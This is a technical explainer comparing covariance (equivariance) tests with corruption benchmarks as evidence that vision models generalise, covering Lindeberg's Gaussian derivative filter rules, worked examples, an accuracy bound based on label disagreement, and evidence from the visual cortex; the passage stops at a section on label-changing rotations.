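# Covariance under image transformations, compared with corruption benchmarks, as evidence that vision models generalise reliably

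## What are covariance and corruption robustness?

A vision model is a computer program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image or video and returns a description of it, such as a class label ("dog"), the outline of an object or the answer to a question. Developers set the model's parameters by training it on example images. Researchers examine two properties, covariance and corruption robustness, to find out whether the model will still work on images unlike those examples.

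A covariance check tests whether a model's response changes as it should when an image is transformed. For example, a tester might give a model two copies of a photograph, with a dog 100 pixels tall in the first and 200 in the second. The tester specifies in advance how the two responses should be related. The label should stay the same, whether or not it is correct, and any box the model draws around the dog should become twice as tall. The tester then measures how far the responses depart from this rule, which doesn't require knowing that the animal is a dog. A corruption benchmark is a published test set, made by applying a fixed list of distortions, such as noise, blur and fog, to labelled photographs. A model's score depends on how many of the distorted images it labels correctly, so the benchmark needs the correct labels.

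Resizing an image can still change recent models' answers. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) examines vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Many of them divide an image into tiles whose layout depends on the input size, so a small resize can change the layout. Resizes that changed the layout turned correct answers into incorrect ones, or the reverse, more often than resizes to nearby sizes that kept the same layout.

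### A rule for the response

Write x for the image, T for a transformation such as doubling its size, and f for the model or any layer inside it. The function f is covariant under T if there is a corresponding transformation T′ of the response such that

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

for every image x. On the left, the tester transforms the image and then runs the model. On the right, the tester runs the model on the original and transforms the response. Covariance means that both routes end in the same place. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, state the equation for whole families of transformations and add a consistency requirement: the response transformations must combine as the image transformations do. Doubling an image twice quadruples it, so applying the T′ for doubling twice must give the T′ for quadrupling.

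The equation means little unless T′ is restricted. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (2020) requires in its definition that T′ not depend on the image. Lenc and Vedaldi point out in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) that if f loses no information, a suitable T′ always exists, because one can reconstruct the image from the response, transform it, and run f again. Such a T′ can be as complicated as the model itself, so they look for a simple T′, such as a linear one, that works for all images.

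The Sobel filter, which detects edges by measuring how brightness changes from left to right, gives a simple example of T′. Its response is positive where the right side is brighter. Turning a photograph by 180 degrees swaps the bright and dark sides of each edge, so the map of responses turns with the picture and every sign flips. Here T is the turn, and T′ is the turn plus a reversal of signs. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, ran this filter on all 65,536 possible two-tone images of four by four pixels and computed how much a coarse summary of its output before the turn reveals about the output after it. On a scale where 1 means that each determines the other exactly, the 180-degree turn scored 1 and a quarter turn scored 0.195. After a quarter turn, the filter measures what used to be the change from top to bottom, and no T′ can supply that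 information because the original left-to-right response mostly lacks it.

The simplest covariance error is the squared distance between f(Tx) and T′f(x). It is reliable only if the tester chooses the right T′. Someone who assumed that T′ must equal T would report a large error for the upside-down Sobel response, although the filter follows an exact rule.

Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing, so that f(Tx) = f(x). A class label should be invariant to size and viewpoint, since a dog is still a dog from across the street. A layer that detects edges should not be invariant, because if its responses stayed the same wherever the edges lay, later layers could not distinguish two eyes above a muzzle from two eyes beside it. Cohen and Welling prefer covariance to invariance inside a network for this reason. Covariance can also be used to produce invariance. If a layer's map of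 responses moves when the dog moves, the largest value in the map does not depend on the dog's position, provided the dog stays in the frame. Lindeberg (2023), in *Covariance properties under natural image transformations for the generalized Gaussian derivative model*, likewise argues that covariance in the early stages of vision allows invariance in the later ones.

### Covariant or equivariant

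Most machine-learning papers call this property equivariance. Tony Lindeberg, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm whose theory of image filters underlies much of the work on rescaling, keeps the word "covariance" because it is used in physics and in scale-space theory, the study of images at successive levels of blur. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, add that "equi", read literally, suggests that the same transformation appears on both sides of the equation, whereas "co" requires only that the response vary along with the image. "Covariance" therefore fits their filters better, because T′ can differ from T by a factor that depends on the amount of rescaling.

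Papers on vision models usually use "covariant" and "equivariant" to mean the same thing. Cohen and Welling write "equivariant" and also let T and T′ differ, and Lenc and Vedaldi mention "co-variant" as a synonym. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (2023) distinguishes the two, mainly using "covariance" for changes in the coordinates an investigator chooses and "equivariance" for regularities of the physical world. Few papers on vision models follow this distinction. Neither word refers here to the statistical covariance of two random variables.

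### Proof, measurement and accuracy

Researchers support claims about transformed images with three kinds of evidence, and the literature often runs them together.

Sometimes a network's design makes it covariant, whatever parameter values it learns in training. The standard example is covariance under shifts. A convolutional layer applies the same filter weights at every position in the image. If the image moves ten pixels to the right, the patch at position p moves to p + 10, where the filter produces the same number as before. The whole response map therefore moves ten pixels to the right. This argument doesn't depend on what is in the image, so it holds for every image, including those not yet taken. Perzanowski and Lindeberg prove a comparable result for changes of size.

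Such a proof holds only under its assumptions, and real photographs can break them. Cohen and Welling qualify the argument about shifts with the phrase "up to edge-effects". Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested AFC, a network whose design guarantees an unchanged output under cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side re-enters on the other. When a camera turns slightly, one column disappears at the edge and a new one comes into view on the other side, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Shifman and Weiss used the network's internal representation to find the picture most similar to each test image among 1,300 others of the same class. For about one test image in ten, at least one realistic one-pixel shift changed the match.

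Where no proof exists, a tester can measure covariance in the finished network by running it on original and transformed images and computing the error. This works for any model, including one not designed to be covariant. Augmentation, which means training on rescaled or rotated copies of images, usually makes responses more consistent, but Schlesinger and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee covariance. A measurement also covers only the images and transformations tested. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) distinguish full from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted version, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that resemble its training images. Testers therefore cannot distinguish the two using only images that resemble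 the training images.

Accuracy on transformed images is a different kind of evidence from a covariance measurement, because it compares a model's outputs with the correct labels rather than with its outputs on the original images. Accuracy can stay the same even when individual labels change. Suppose a model labels 100 photographs at two sizes and gets 70 right at both, 10 right only at the small size, 10 right only at the large size and 10 wrong at both. Its accuracy is 80% at each size, but at least 20 of its labels changed. Conversely, a model that labelled every photograph "dog" would be perfectly invariant even though almost all its labels were wrong.

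Trained networks show a milder version of this gap. Shifman and Weiss found that DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a very large image collection, supported 84% accuracy on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, usually with 1,000 classes. AFC supported 75%. Under a random one-pixel shift, however, DINOv2's closest match stayed the same in only 85% of cases, compared with 96% for AFC.

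Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define both corruption robustness and perturbation robustness. Corruption robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c, where y is the true label. Their test set ImageNet-C measures this by applying 15 types of distortion at five strengths each. Perturbation robustness is the probability that f(ε(x)) = f(x) for a small change ε, which doesn't depend on the true label. It measures invariance, but only of the final label. Fog and noise have no rule like the one for rescaling that describes how responses inside the network should change, because each fog cloud is random and nobody can write down a T′ that turns the response to a clear photograph into the response to a foggy one.

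The terms used in a paper do not always show which kind of evidence it contains. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) reports on "transformation invariance", but it plots accuracy on enlarged, shifted and resampled photographs. These results are informative, but they do not show how many individual predictions changed.

### What it means to generalise predictably

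A model generalises if it performs well on inputs absent from its training. It generalises predictably if a rule stated beforehand determines its response, or bounds its accuracy, on untested inputs. For example, if doubling an image's size never changes a classifier's label, its accuracy on doubled photographs must equal its accuracy on the originals, so there is no need to test the doubled set. If doubling changes at most 2% of the labels, the two accuracies lie within two percentage points of each other. Predictable accuracy can still be low, since an exactly invariant classifier that is right 40% of the time on the originals will also be right 40% of the time on the doubled photographs.

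Covariance is appealing in practice because it could let a vision system learn from fewer examples. Perzanowski and Lindeberg hold that a system should need to see a new object from only one distance, and they test this by training networks at a single size and evaluating them over a fourfold range of sizes. But covariance holds only under certain conditions. In *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields*, Lindeberg (2026) describes filter responses that "transform in a predictable way" when distance, viewpoint or relative motion changes, provided the visible surface varies slowly across the region the filter covers. He excludes discontinuities and occlusions, where one object hides part of another.

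Without a rule, accuracy is a less certain guide to how a model will handle untested inputs. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pairs of images and asked whether the two depicted the same object at different sizes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since replaced by newer versions, was right on 99.81% of pairs of photographs. On handwritten characters from many scripts, it was right on 82.56%, where guessing would give 50%. The geometry of the task was the same in both cases, but a tester could not have predicted the lower accuracy on characters from the photograph result alone.

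### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is given later. The cause may be weather, a different camera, or objects in unusual positions. As Hendrycks and Dietterich observe, developers judge most classifiers by their accuracy on images set aside from the original collection before training. These test images come from the same source as the training images, so the standard test does not measure how well a model handles a distribution shift.

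Models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images can differ much more on corrupted ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained the same network, a ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the initial parameters and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the fifty copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. There was little or no correlation between a copy's rank on the ordinary test and its rank on the corrupted one. The training data had not determined how the network would behave under pixelation, so its behaviour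 depended on the random seed.

Vishniakov and colleagues found something similar when they compared two network designs trained on the same labelled photographs, a convolutional network (ConvNeXt) and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both scored 85.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Both lost accuracy when the photographs were rescaled and cropped to the centre, but the convolutional network lost less. Cropping removes part of the scene, which may explain some of the loss, but both networks received the same crops.

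Ordinary test accuracy is still a fair guide for telling a weak model from a strong one. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, across many models and several kinds of shift, accuracy on shifted images rises almost linearly with accuracy on familiar ones, although some ImageNet-C corruptions are exceptions. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, repeated training runs varied only slightly more on shifted data than on familiar data (2.6 against 2.0 percentage points on average, excluding two datasets). But ordinary accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between two models with the same score, or for predicting how much accuracy either will lose on shifted images.

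Covariance checks and corruption benchmarks test how a vision model handles different kinds of distribution shift. A covariance check uses shifts, such as a change of size, for which the correct response can be specified in advance. No such rule specifies how a network's inner layers should respond to fog, pixelation or sensor noise, so a corruption benchmark samples their effects directly. The question is whether obeying a stated rule under a few geometric transformations gives better reason to trust a model on untested images than correctly labelling a large share of a fixed set of corrupted photographs.

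## How should responses change under rescaling, warping and motion?

Lindeberg has derived exact rules for how the responses of one family of image filters should change. He calls this family the generalized Gaussian derivative model and proposes it as a description of early vision in animals and as a first stage for computer vision. Some networks now use filters of this kind. Each filter has a size, a shape, a velocity and a duration. When the viewer moves closer, changes angle or starts moving relative to the object, the rules specify which filter will now respond as another did before. Lindeberg (2023) proves the rules for all these changes acting together in *Unified theory for joint covariance properties under geometric image transformations*.

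### The filters

A filter first averages the video over a small region of space and time. It then measures how that average varies from place to place or from moment to moment. The weights in the average are

T(x, t; s, Σ, τ, v) = g(x − vt; s, Σ) h(t; τ),

where x is a position in the image and t is time. The function g is a two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve:

g(x; s, Σ) = exp(−xᵀΣ⁻¹x / 2s) / (2πs √det Σ).

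The size s is a variance in squared pixels, so a round filter with s = 16 has a standard deviation of four pixels. The bell is round if the 2 × 2 shape matrix Σ is the identity matrix, and an ellipse for most other choices. The bell moves across the image at velocity v, so the average follows a pattern moving at v instead of smearing it. The function h spreads the average over time, with variance τ in squared frames. Applying these weights at every position and moment turns a video f into a smoothed video L.

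The size parameter s and the shape parameter Σ overlap, since doubling s and halving Σ gives the same filter. Lindeberg keeps both so that he can treat a plain change of size separately from a warp.

The second step takes derivatives of L. First derivatives across the image respond to edges, and second derivatives respond to bars and blobs. For changes over time, Lindeberg uses the velocity-adapted derivative v₁∂₁ + v₂∂₂ + ∂ₜ, which is the rate of change at a point travelling with velocity v. It is zero for a pattern that moves at v and doesn't otherwise change.

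Wider smoothing flattens an image and so shrinks its derivatives. To compensate, Lindeberg multiplies a spatial derivative of order m by s^(m/2) and a temporal derivative of order n by τ^(n/2). He calls the results scale-normalised derivatives. For an elongated filter, the spatial factor also depends on the filter's width in the direction of the derivative.

The Gaussian shape follows from assumptions about smoothing. For still images, Lindeberg assumes that smoothing is linear, treats every position alike, and never raises a local peak of brightness or lowers a local trough. He also assumes that two rounds of smoothing amount to one larger round. Together with mirror symmetry and some regularity conditions, these assumptions allow only round or elliptical Gaussians. As s grows, brightness spreads through the image as heat spreads through a metal plate. The filters that a network learns from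 data need not satisfy these assumptions, and if they don't, the proofs don't cover them.

### From a three-dimensional scene to a linear formula

Perspective is not linear, but over a small enough patch of surface it nearly is. Suppose a camera points at a spot on a flat wall at distance Z, and the wall slants away at an angle σ, where σ = 0 means that the wall faces the camera squarely. A mark on the wall at distance ξ from that spot, measured along the slope, appears in the image at

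ξ cos σ / (Z + ξ sin σ),

in units of the camera's focal length. If ξ is much smaller than Z, the denominator is close to Z and the position is close to (cos σ / Z) ξ. A mark at the same distance across the slope appears at ξ / Z. The image of a small patch is therefore a copy of the pattern on the wall, with an overall magnification of 1/Z and a further compression by cos σ in one direction. Moving the camera closer changes the magnification. Moving it to the side changes the compression and its direction, which makes the change an affine warp.

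Relative motion adds a displacement that grows with time. Over a few frames, most smooth motion is close to constant velocity, so a point at x moves to x + ut. This is a Galilean transformation, and u is the added velocity. Lindeberg includes one more change, which has to do with the event and not with the viewpoint: the same gesture or movement may happen faster or slower on another occasion. Together, the four changes give

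x′ = S_x(Ax + ut), t′ = S_t t,

where S_x is the magnification, A is the affine warp and S_t is the factor by which the event's duration grows. The velocity u stands inside the bracket because distance shrinks apparent motion as well as apparent size. Any two views of the same small patch are also related by a formula of this kind, so a vision system can compare them without first building a three-dimensional model of the scene.

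The linear formula's error grows with the size of the patch. For a wall ten metres away with a slant of 60 degrees, the formula misplaces a mark half a metre from the centre by about 4% of its distance from the centre of the image, and a mark five centimetres from the centre by about 0.4%. Lindeberg (2025), in *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex*, lists the other omissions: the curvature of the surface, strong non-rigid deformation, and rapid acceleration while the filter is averaging. The formula also holds S_x fixed during that time, so it ignores the growth of an approaching object's image. Jumps in depth and changes in lighting need separate treatment.

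Lindeberg limits these errors by using a separate linear formula at each point and moment. Where the right formula changes noticeably within one receptive field, he recommends smaller or briefer filters. Resizing a stored photograph avoids the problem because it rescales the image exactly, apart from the effects of pixel sampling. A resize test is therefore easier than one in which a camera moves towards a scene with depth.

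### The matching rules

Each rule comes from the same calculation, which is simplest for a change of size. Let f′ be the magnified image, so that f′(x′) = f(x) whenever x′ = Sx. Its smoothed value at x′ is

L′(x′; s′) = ∫ g(ξ′; s′) f′(x′ − ξ′) dξ′,

where ξ′ runs over all offsets from x′. Now write each offset as ξ′ = Sξ. The brightness f′(x′ − ξ′) becomes f(x − ξ), and the element of area dξ′ becomes S² dξ. If s′ = S²s, the exponent |ξ′|²/2s′ in the Gaussian becomes |ξ|²/2s, and the factor 1/(2πs′) in front becomes 1/(2πS²s). The two factors of S² cancel, leaving

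L′(x′; S²s) = L(x; s).

Doubling the size of the image therefore requires a filter twice as wide, with four times the variance. The calculation does not depend on what the image shows. Lindeberg requires only that the image's brightness be bounded and locally integrable, so that the integral exists.

For an affine warp, the substitution is ξ′ = Aξ. The exponent contains ξᵀAᵀ(Σ′)⁻¹Aξ, which equals the original ξᵀΣ⁻¹ξ if

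Σ′ = AΣAᵀ.

The determinant of A also cancels, because it appears once in the element of area and its inverse appears in front of the Gaussian. If the wall turns from facing the camera to a slant of 60 degrees, A halves one direction and leaves the other unchanged. A round filter with Σ = I must then become an ellipse with variances ¼ and 1, which makes it half as wide as it is tall.

An added velocity changes only the filter's own velocity. With x′ = x + ut and

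v′ = v + u,

the argument of the moving Gaussian is x′ − v′t = x + ut − (v + u)t = x − vt, exactly as before. Suppose a filter follows a cyclist who crosses the image at three pixels per frame. If the camera starts to turn with the cyclist and thereby subtracts two pixels per frame, the matching filter has a velocity of one pixel per frame.

A change in an event's duration works like a change of size along the time axis. If the event takes S_t times as long, the temporal variance must become

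τ′ = S_t² τ.

The pattern also crosses the image more slowly, so the filter's velocity must become v/S_t. In places, both 2023 papers misprint the transformation of time as t′ = S_t² t. The joint proof uses t′ = S_t t, which agrees with the rule for τ.

The rules interact because magnification, warping and slowing all change velocities. The combined rule can be found by tracking a point that starts at x₀ and moves at velocity v. After the transformation, its position is S_x(Ax₀ + (Av + u)t). Since t = t′/S_t, its new velocity is (S_x/S_t)(Av + u).

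| Change | Image coordinates | Matching filter |
|---|---|---|
| Magnification | x′ = S_x x | s′ = S_x² s, v′ = S_x v |
| Affine warp | x′ = Ax | Σ′ = AΣAᵀ, v′ = Av |
| Added velocity | x′ = x + ut | v′ = v + u |
| Change of duration | t′ = S_t t | τ′ = S_t² τ, v′ = v/S_t |
| All together | x′ = S_x(Ax + ut), t′ = S_t t | s′ = S_x² s, Σ′ = AΣAᵀ, τ′ = S_t² τ, v′ = (S_x/S_t)(Av + u) |

The order of the changes matters. In the cyclist example, adding a velocity of −2 and then doubling the image gives 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 pixels per frame. Doubling the image first and then adding −2 gives 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. A tester who measures u in the magnified image but uses the combined formula will choose the wrong filter and measure a spurious covariance error.

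Under these rules, T′ for this family of filters moves each response to its new position and assigns it to a filter with new parameters. The family as a whole is covariant under rescaling, but a single filter is not, because its response to the magnified image is generally different. A real system contains only some of the family, so the rule fails at the ends of the system's range. For example, if the largest filter has s = 64, doubling the image requires a filter with s = 256, which the system lacks.

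### A worked example

Take a bright blob on a dark background. Its brightness is 1 at the centre and falls off as a Gaussian of variance s₀. Smoothing it with a round filter of variance s produces a wider and lower blob, with variance s₀ + s and height s₀/(s₀ + s). The Laplacian, which is the sum of the second derivatives in two perpendicular directions, measures how sharply the brightness curves. At the centre its size is the height multiplied by 2/(s₀ + s). Multiplying by s, to normalise for scale, gives a response of size

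2 s s₀ / (s₀ + s)².

With s₀ = s = 4, the response is 0.5. Magnifying the image by 2 raises s₀ to 16, and the filter at s = 4 now gives 0.32. Under the matching rule, s becomes 2² × 4 = 16, which restores the response to 0.5. Without the normalising factor s, the matched responses would differ by a factor of four, at 0.125 before the magnification and 0.031 after it.

The same formula shows how a system could find the right filter without knowing the magnification. For any blob, the response reaches its maximum of 0.5 when s = s₀. A system that runs filters of many sizes and keeps the largest response therefore gets a result that doesn't depend on the blob's size, and it can work out that size from which filter gave the largest response. With only a few filter sizes, the result is approximate. If the system has filters at s = 4 and s = 16 but none between them, a blob with s₀ = 8 gives a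 largest response of 0.44 instead of 0.5.

Turning the surface by 60 degrees, instead of magnifying it, changes the original blob into an ellipse with variances 1 and 4. The old round filter then gives a response of 0.41, and changing its size raises this to at most about 0.47. An elliptical filter with the same variances as the blob restores the response to 0.5 if each second derivative is multiplied by the filter's variance in that direction. A family of round filters can therefore be covariant under rescaling and rotation but not under general affine warps.

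Suppose the original blob drifts at two pixels per frame and the filter averages over time with a Gaussian of variance τ = 4. A filter with velocity v = 0 smears the blob along its path, and its response when the blob is centred drops to 0.19. A filter with v = 2 follows the blob and gives 0.5.

Some derivatives match under fewer transformations than the Laplacian does. Lindeberg shows that normalised derivatives in a single direction match under any combination of rescaling and rotation. They also match when the warp stretches the image along the filter's own axes and the derivative is taken along one of them. Under a general affine warp they do not match, even with the right Σ′. He therefore defines a normalised gradient, a pair of derivatives that accounts for the filter's whole shape. It matches under every non-singular affine warp up to an unknown rotation, so a tester can compare the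 gradient's length between two views but not its direction. Ordinary time derivatives have a similar problem, because a static pattern starts to change at each pixel when the camera starts to turn. The velocity-adapted derivative stays the same if v follows the rule.

### Filters that use only past frames

A Gaussian in time extends in both directions, so it needs frames that have not yet arrived. That is no obstacle with recorded video, but an animal or a robot has to respond as events happen. For this case Lindeberg replaces the Gaussian with the time-causal limit kernel, a chain of simple integrators. Each integrator keeps a running average in which older input fades exponentially. Its time constant sets how slowly the input fades, and the time constants along the chain are

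μ_k = c^(−k) √(c² − 1) √τ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where c is a fixed number greater than 1, often √2 or 2. The variances of chained filters add up, and the squares of these time constants sum to τ.

Multiplying every time constant in the series by c gives the same series plus one longer time constant. This leaves the filter's shape unchanged and multiplies its duration by c. A system can thus produce each longer filter from the previous one by adding a single integrator, slower than all the others, which gives durations of √τ, c√τ, c²√τ and so on.

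Because of this ladder of durations, exact covariance holds only for S_t = cⁱ, where i is a whole number. With c = 2, an event that takes twice as long matches the filter one step up the ladder, and an event that takes four times as long matches the filter two steps up. An event that takes 1.5 times as long falls between two steps, so its best match is approximate. The formula for a single filter can be stretched by any factor, so the limitation comes from the set of durations and not from the filter's shape. A smaller c puts the steps closer together.

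A real system must also truncate the infinite chain of integrators, so it obeys the covariance rule only approximately, even at the permitted factors. Lindeberg finds that four to eight integrators are often enough. Accounting for 99.6% of the variance τ takes four integrators with c = 2, or eight with the finer spacing of scales at c = √2.

### Why a vision system might need these properties

Animals recognise objects from many distances and angles, although the responses of their early visual neurons depend heavily on both. Lindeberg argues that filters which ignore this dependence introduce an error that later processing can hardly remove. For example, when two eyes look at the same slanted surface from different directions, each through a round receptive field, the receptive fields cover two different ellipses on the surface. The difference between the responses then depends partly on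 the surface and partly on the eyes having sampled different pieces of it. If the receptive fields are instead ellipses that follow the matching rule, they cover the same piece of surface, and this source of error disappears to the accuracy of the linear formula.

In an experiment that Lindeberg and Gårding published in 1997, a program estimated the orientation of a surface from one or two images and used each estimate to adjust the shape of its filters. After two or three rounds, the error was about a tenth of that with round filters. This is good evidence that matched filters help to measure surface orientation, a task that depends directly on how the image is compressed. It is weaker evidence about recognition, where a system might tolerate the mismatch or learn from examples to compensate for it. Lindeberg allows that a sufficiently good approximation to covariance may be enough.

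Applying the matching rules also requires knowing the transformation's parameters (S_x, A, u and S_t), which are not given in ordinary vision. Lindeberg describes recovering them as a separate, inverse problem, which a single pair of measurements may not be enough to solve. Covariance guarantees that a matching response exists in the full family of filters, but recognition also requires a procedure for finding it, such as keeping the largest response in the blob example.

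### Evidence from the visual cortex

The matching rules are theorems about filters, so they hold whether or not any brain uses them. Lindeberg hypothesises that simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, form a covariant family. Simple cells are neurons that have separate regions where light excites or inhibits them and that add up their input roughly linearly. If the hypothesis is right, their receptive fields should vary in all the ways the rules require. Lindeberg lists seven: size, orientation, elongation, a further aspect of spatial shape, preferred direction of motion, preferred speed, and duration.

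Recordings from individual cells support the model's description of single receptive fields. In earlier work, Lindeberg found that his filters qualitatively matched the shapes of receptive fields measured by several laboratories well. This agreement doesn't show that covariance explains the shapes. Other researchers have fitted simple cells with Gabor filters, which are waves under a Gaussian envelope. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field obtained similar receptive fields by training a model to represent natural images with few active units, without building in any covariance rules. Lindeberg replies that the structure of the environment also shapes the statistics of natural images, so learning and mathematical derivation should lead to similar filters. That is plausible, but it means that we can't use the shapes of individual receptive fields to decide between the explanations. A better test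 is to measure how the shapes vary across the whole population of cells.

The variation in orientation is well established. In the visual cortex of higher mammals, neighbouring neurons prefer similar orientations, and the preferred orientation changes continuously around points called pinwheels. There is only indirect evidence that receptive fields also vary in elongation. Blasdel found in 1992 that neurons near the centre of a pinwheel are less selective for orientation than neurons further out, and Nauhaus and colleagues reported the same in 2008. Lindeberg's model would produce this pattern if receptive fields were nearly round at the centre and became more elongated outwards. However, he notes that the 2008 measurements probably included complex cells, which don't sum their input linearly. His prediction applies to complex cells only if they combine the outputs of simple cells in the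 way he assumes.

Physiologists have recorded neurons that prefer different velocities, as the rule v′ = v + u requires. *Direction and speed selectivity properties for spatio-temporal receptive fields* (2025) extends the hypothesis to the middle temporal area, a motion-processing region that receives input from the primary visual cortex. It suggests that the two areas together represent the range of directions and speeds of local motion. Covariance would explain why cells prefer different velocities, but this variety would also be useful just for detecting motion.

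The prediction about size is the hardest of the seven to test. Several experiments have found that primates recognise objects over a wide range of sizes, which fits covariant early filters followed by invariant later stages. But invariance at the end of the process doesn't show how the early stages achieve it. Lindeberg alternatively proposes that the primary visual cortex contains only the smallest and briefest filters, and that later areas produce the larger and longer-lasting ones by further smoothing. Since he accepts either arrangement, finding little variation in the size of simple cells' receptive fields would not refute the theory as a whole.

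His predictions about shape and speed are more specific. If the cortex covers a large part of the affine warps, the length-to-width ratio, or elongation, of the Gaussian envelope should vary between simple cells. Lindeberg then describes two incompatible possibilities. Elongation and preferred speed may vary independently, so that a plot of one against the other fills an area, or the cells that cover a range of speeds may all have nearly the same elongation. The second would need far fewer combinations of filters, but an animal could then judge the slant of a moving surface accurately only while its eyes were following that surface. Lindeberg proposes both for experimenters to test, and describes the present support for the overall hypothesis as partial.

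## What does covariance imply about untested images?

Lindeberg's matching rules describe filters at the start of a vision system, but accuracy depends on the label at the end. Suppose the later stages turn the filters' covariant responses into a label that doubling does not change. If doubling never changes the correct label either, the system labels the same images correctly before and after doubling, so its accuracy does not change.

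Trained classifiers seldom keep every label. The argument still works if they keep most of them.

### The accuracy bound

Let A be the accuracy on the original images, A_T the accuracy on the transformed ones, and D the disagreement rate. Assume that the transformation T leaves every correct label unchanged. The images whose predicted label changes fall into three groups:

- a share p, which the classifier labels correctly before the transformation and wrongly after it;
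- a share q, which it labels wrongly before and correctly after;
- a share r, to which it gives two different wrong labels.

Images whose predicted label stays the same count equally towards both accuracies. Therefore

D = p + q + r and A_T = A − p + q,

which gives

|A_T − A| = |q − p| ≤ p + q ≤ D.

A classifier's accuracy on the original images and its accuracy on the transformed images differ by at most the disagreement rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. If a classifier is 90% accurate on the originals and 4% of its labels change, its accuracy on the transformed images lies between 86% and 94%. It is 86% if every change makes a correct label wrong and 94% if every change corrects a wrong one, so no tighter bound follows from these two numbers alone. The actual difference is often smaller than the disagreement rate because losses and gains partly cancel.

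Measuring D requires no correct labels. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires vision software to meet "prediction-preservation", which engineers can check on unlabelled images, as well as "correctness-preservation", which needs labels. For example, a factory could take 10,000 random frames from its own cameras, run the classifier on each frame at two sizes, and count how often the predicted label changes. If it changes for 400 frames, the factory's disagreement rate is 4%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points of sampling error.

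However, A and D must be measured on the same kind of image. If the 90% comes from ImageNet and the 4% from the factory, the bound shows only that doubling the size lowers the classifier's accuracy in the factory by at most about four points. To find the factory accuracy itself, someone has to label a sample of the factory's frames, though only at one size.

### A bound for other outputs

Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025), in *LieAugmenter*, prove a related bound that also covers numerical outputs such as coordinates. It uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is:

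average loss on transformed images ≤ average loss on originals + L × average of ‖f(Tx) − T′f(x)‖₁.

The last term is a covariance error, the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and prescribed outputs. L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the output. The proof first replaces the actual output f(Tx) with the prescribed one, T′f(x), which changes the loss by at most L times the covariance error. It then removes T′ from both the prediction and the correct answer, on the assumption that this leaves the loss unchanged. If the model is exactly covariant, the two average losses are equal.

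Whether that assumption holds depends on the loss. Doubling a picture's width and height also doubles the distance in pixels between a predicted box and the correct one, so a loss measured in pixels violates the assumption. The fraction of the boxes' combined area that they share stays the same.

The disagreement bound is a special case. If we write each class label as a list of zeros with a single 1, any two different labels are 2 apart. Replacing one with another changes the error count by at most 1, so L is ½ and the last term equals D.

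With other outputs the bound can be too loose to help. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits rotated by up to 90 degrees either way and tested them on the remaining angles. A network trained with rotations through the full circle had a covariance error of 3.87 and an accuracy of 99%. Another, trained with Augerino+, a method designed to discover the right transformations, had nearly the same covariance error, 3.97, but an accuracy of 58%. The theorem only sets an upper limit on the loss, so these results don't contradict it. But a user could not have told from the covariance error alone which network to trust. A disagreement rate is easier to interpret because it is already in percentage points of accuracy.

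The disagreement bound also means that a large gap in accuracy implies a disagreement rate at least as large. The same experiment included a network of Cohen and Welling's type, which Santos-Escriche and colleagues describe as invariant to quarter turns by design. A half-turn is two quarter turns and moves every test angle into the training range, so an exactly invariant classifier would have been as accurate at the test angles as on new digits at the training angles. This network scored 55.6% at the test angles, although the same design scored 96.8% when trained and tested on all angles. Unless the network also did badly within its training range, a half-turn must have changed the label it gave to roughly 40% of the digits. The classifier as a whole evidently lacked the invariance it was designed to have. A final layer that weights each image position separately would be enough to remove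 that invariance.

### Invariance without accuracy

A classifier that labels every image "cat" gives perfectly consistent labels, but on a test set with 1,000 equally common classes it is 0.1% accurate both before and after doubling. Covariance implies that a model is as accurate on the transformed images as on the originals, so the tester must establish separately that it is accurate on the originals.

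Training that rewards invariance can push a network some way towards this useless case. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, trained small networks on digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. A network trained with augmentation alone was 94.0% accurate. Adding a penalty for any change in the raw outputs under rotation cut the covariance error from 98.6 to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 87.9%. A network can reduce such a penalty by responding less to every change in its input, including the changes that distinguish one digit from another. Measurements of the networks' sensitivity supported this explanation. A third network, with invariance built into its first layer, had no covariance error and was 94.6% accurate, so the loss of accuracy came from the penalty and not from invariance itself.

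Invariance can also help a network learn to be accurate from limited data. *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (2016) derives a smaller bound on the gap between training and test error when a learning method treats transformed copies of an image as the same input, because the training examples then have fewer distinct inputs to cover. The theorem doesn't compare accuracy on transformed images with accuracy on the originals.

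### When the correct label changes

Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. A classifier invariant to this rotation must give both the same label, so it gets at least one wrong.

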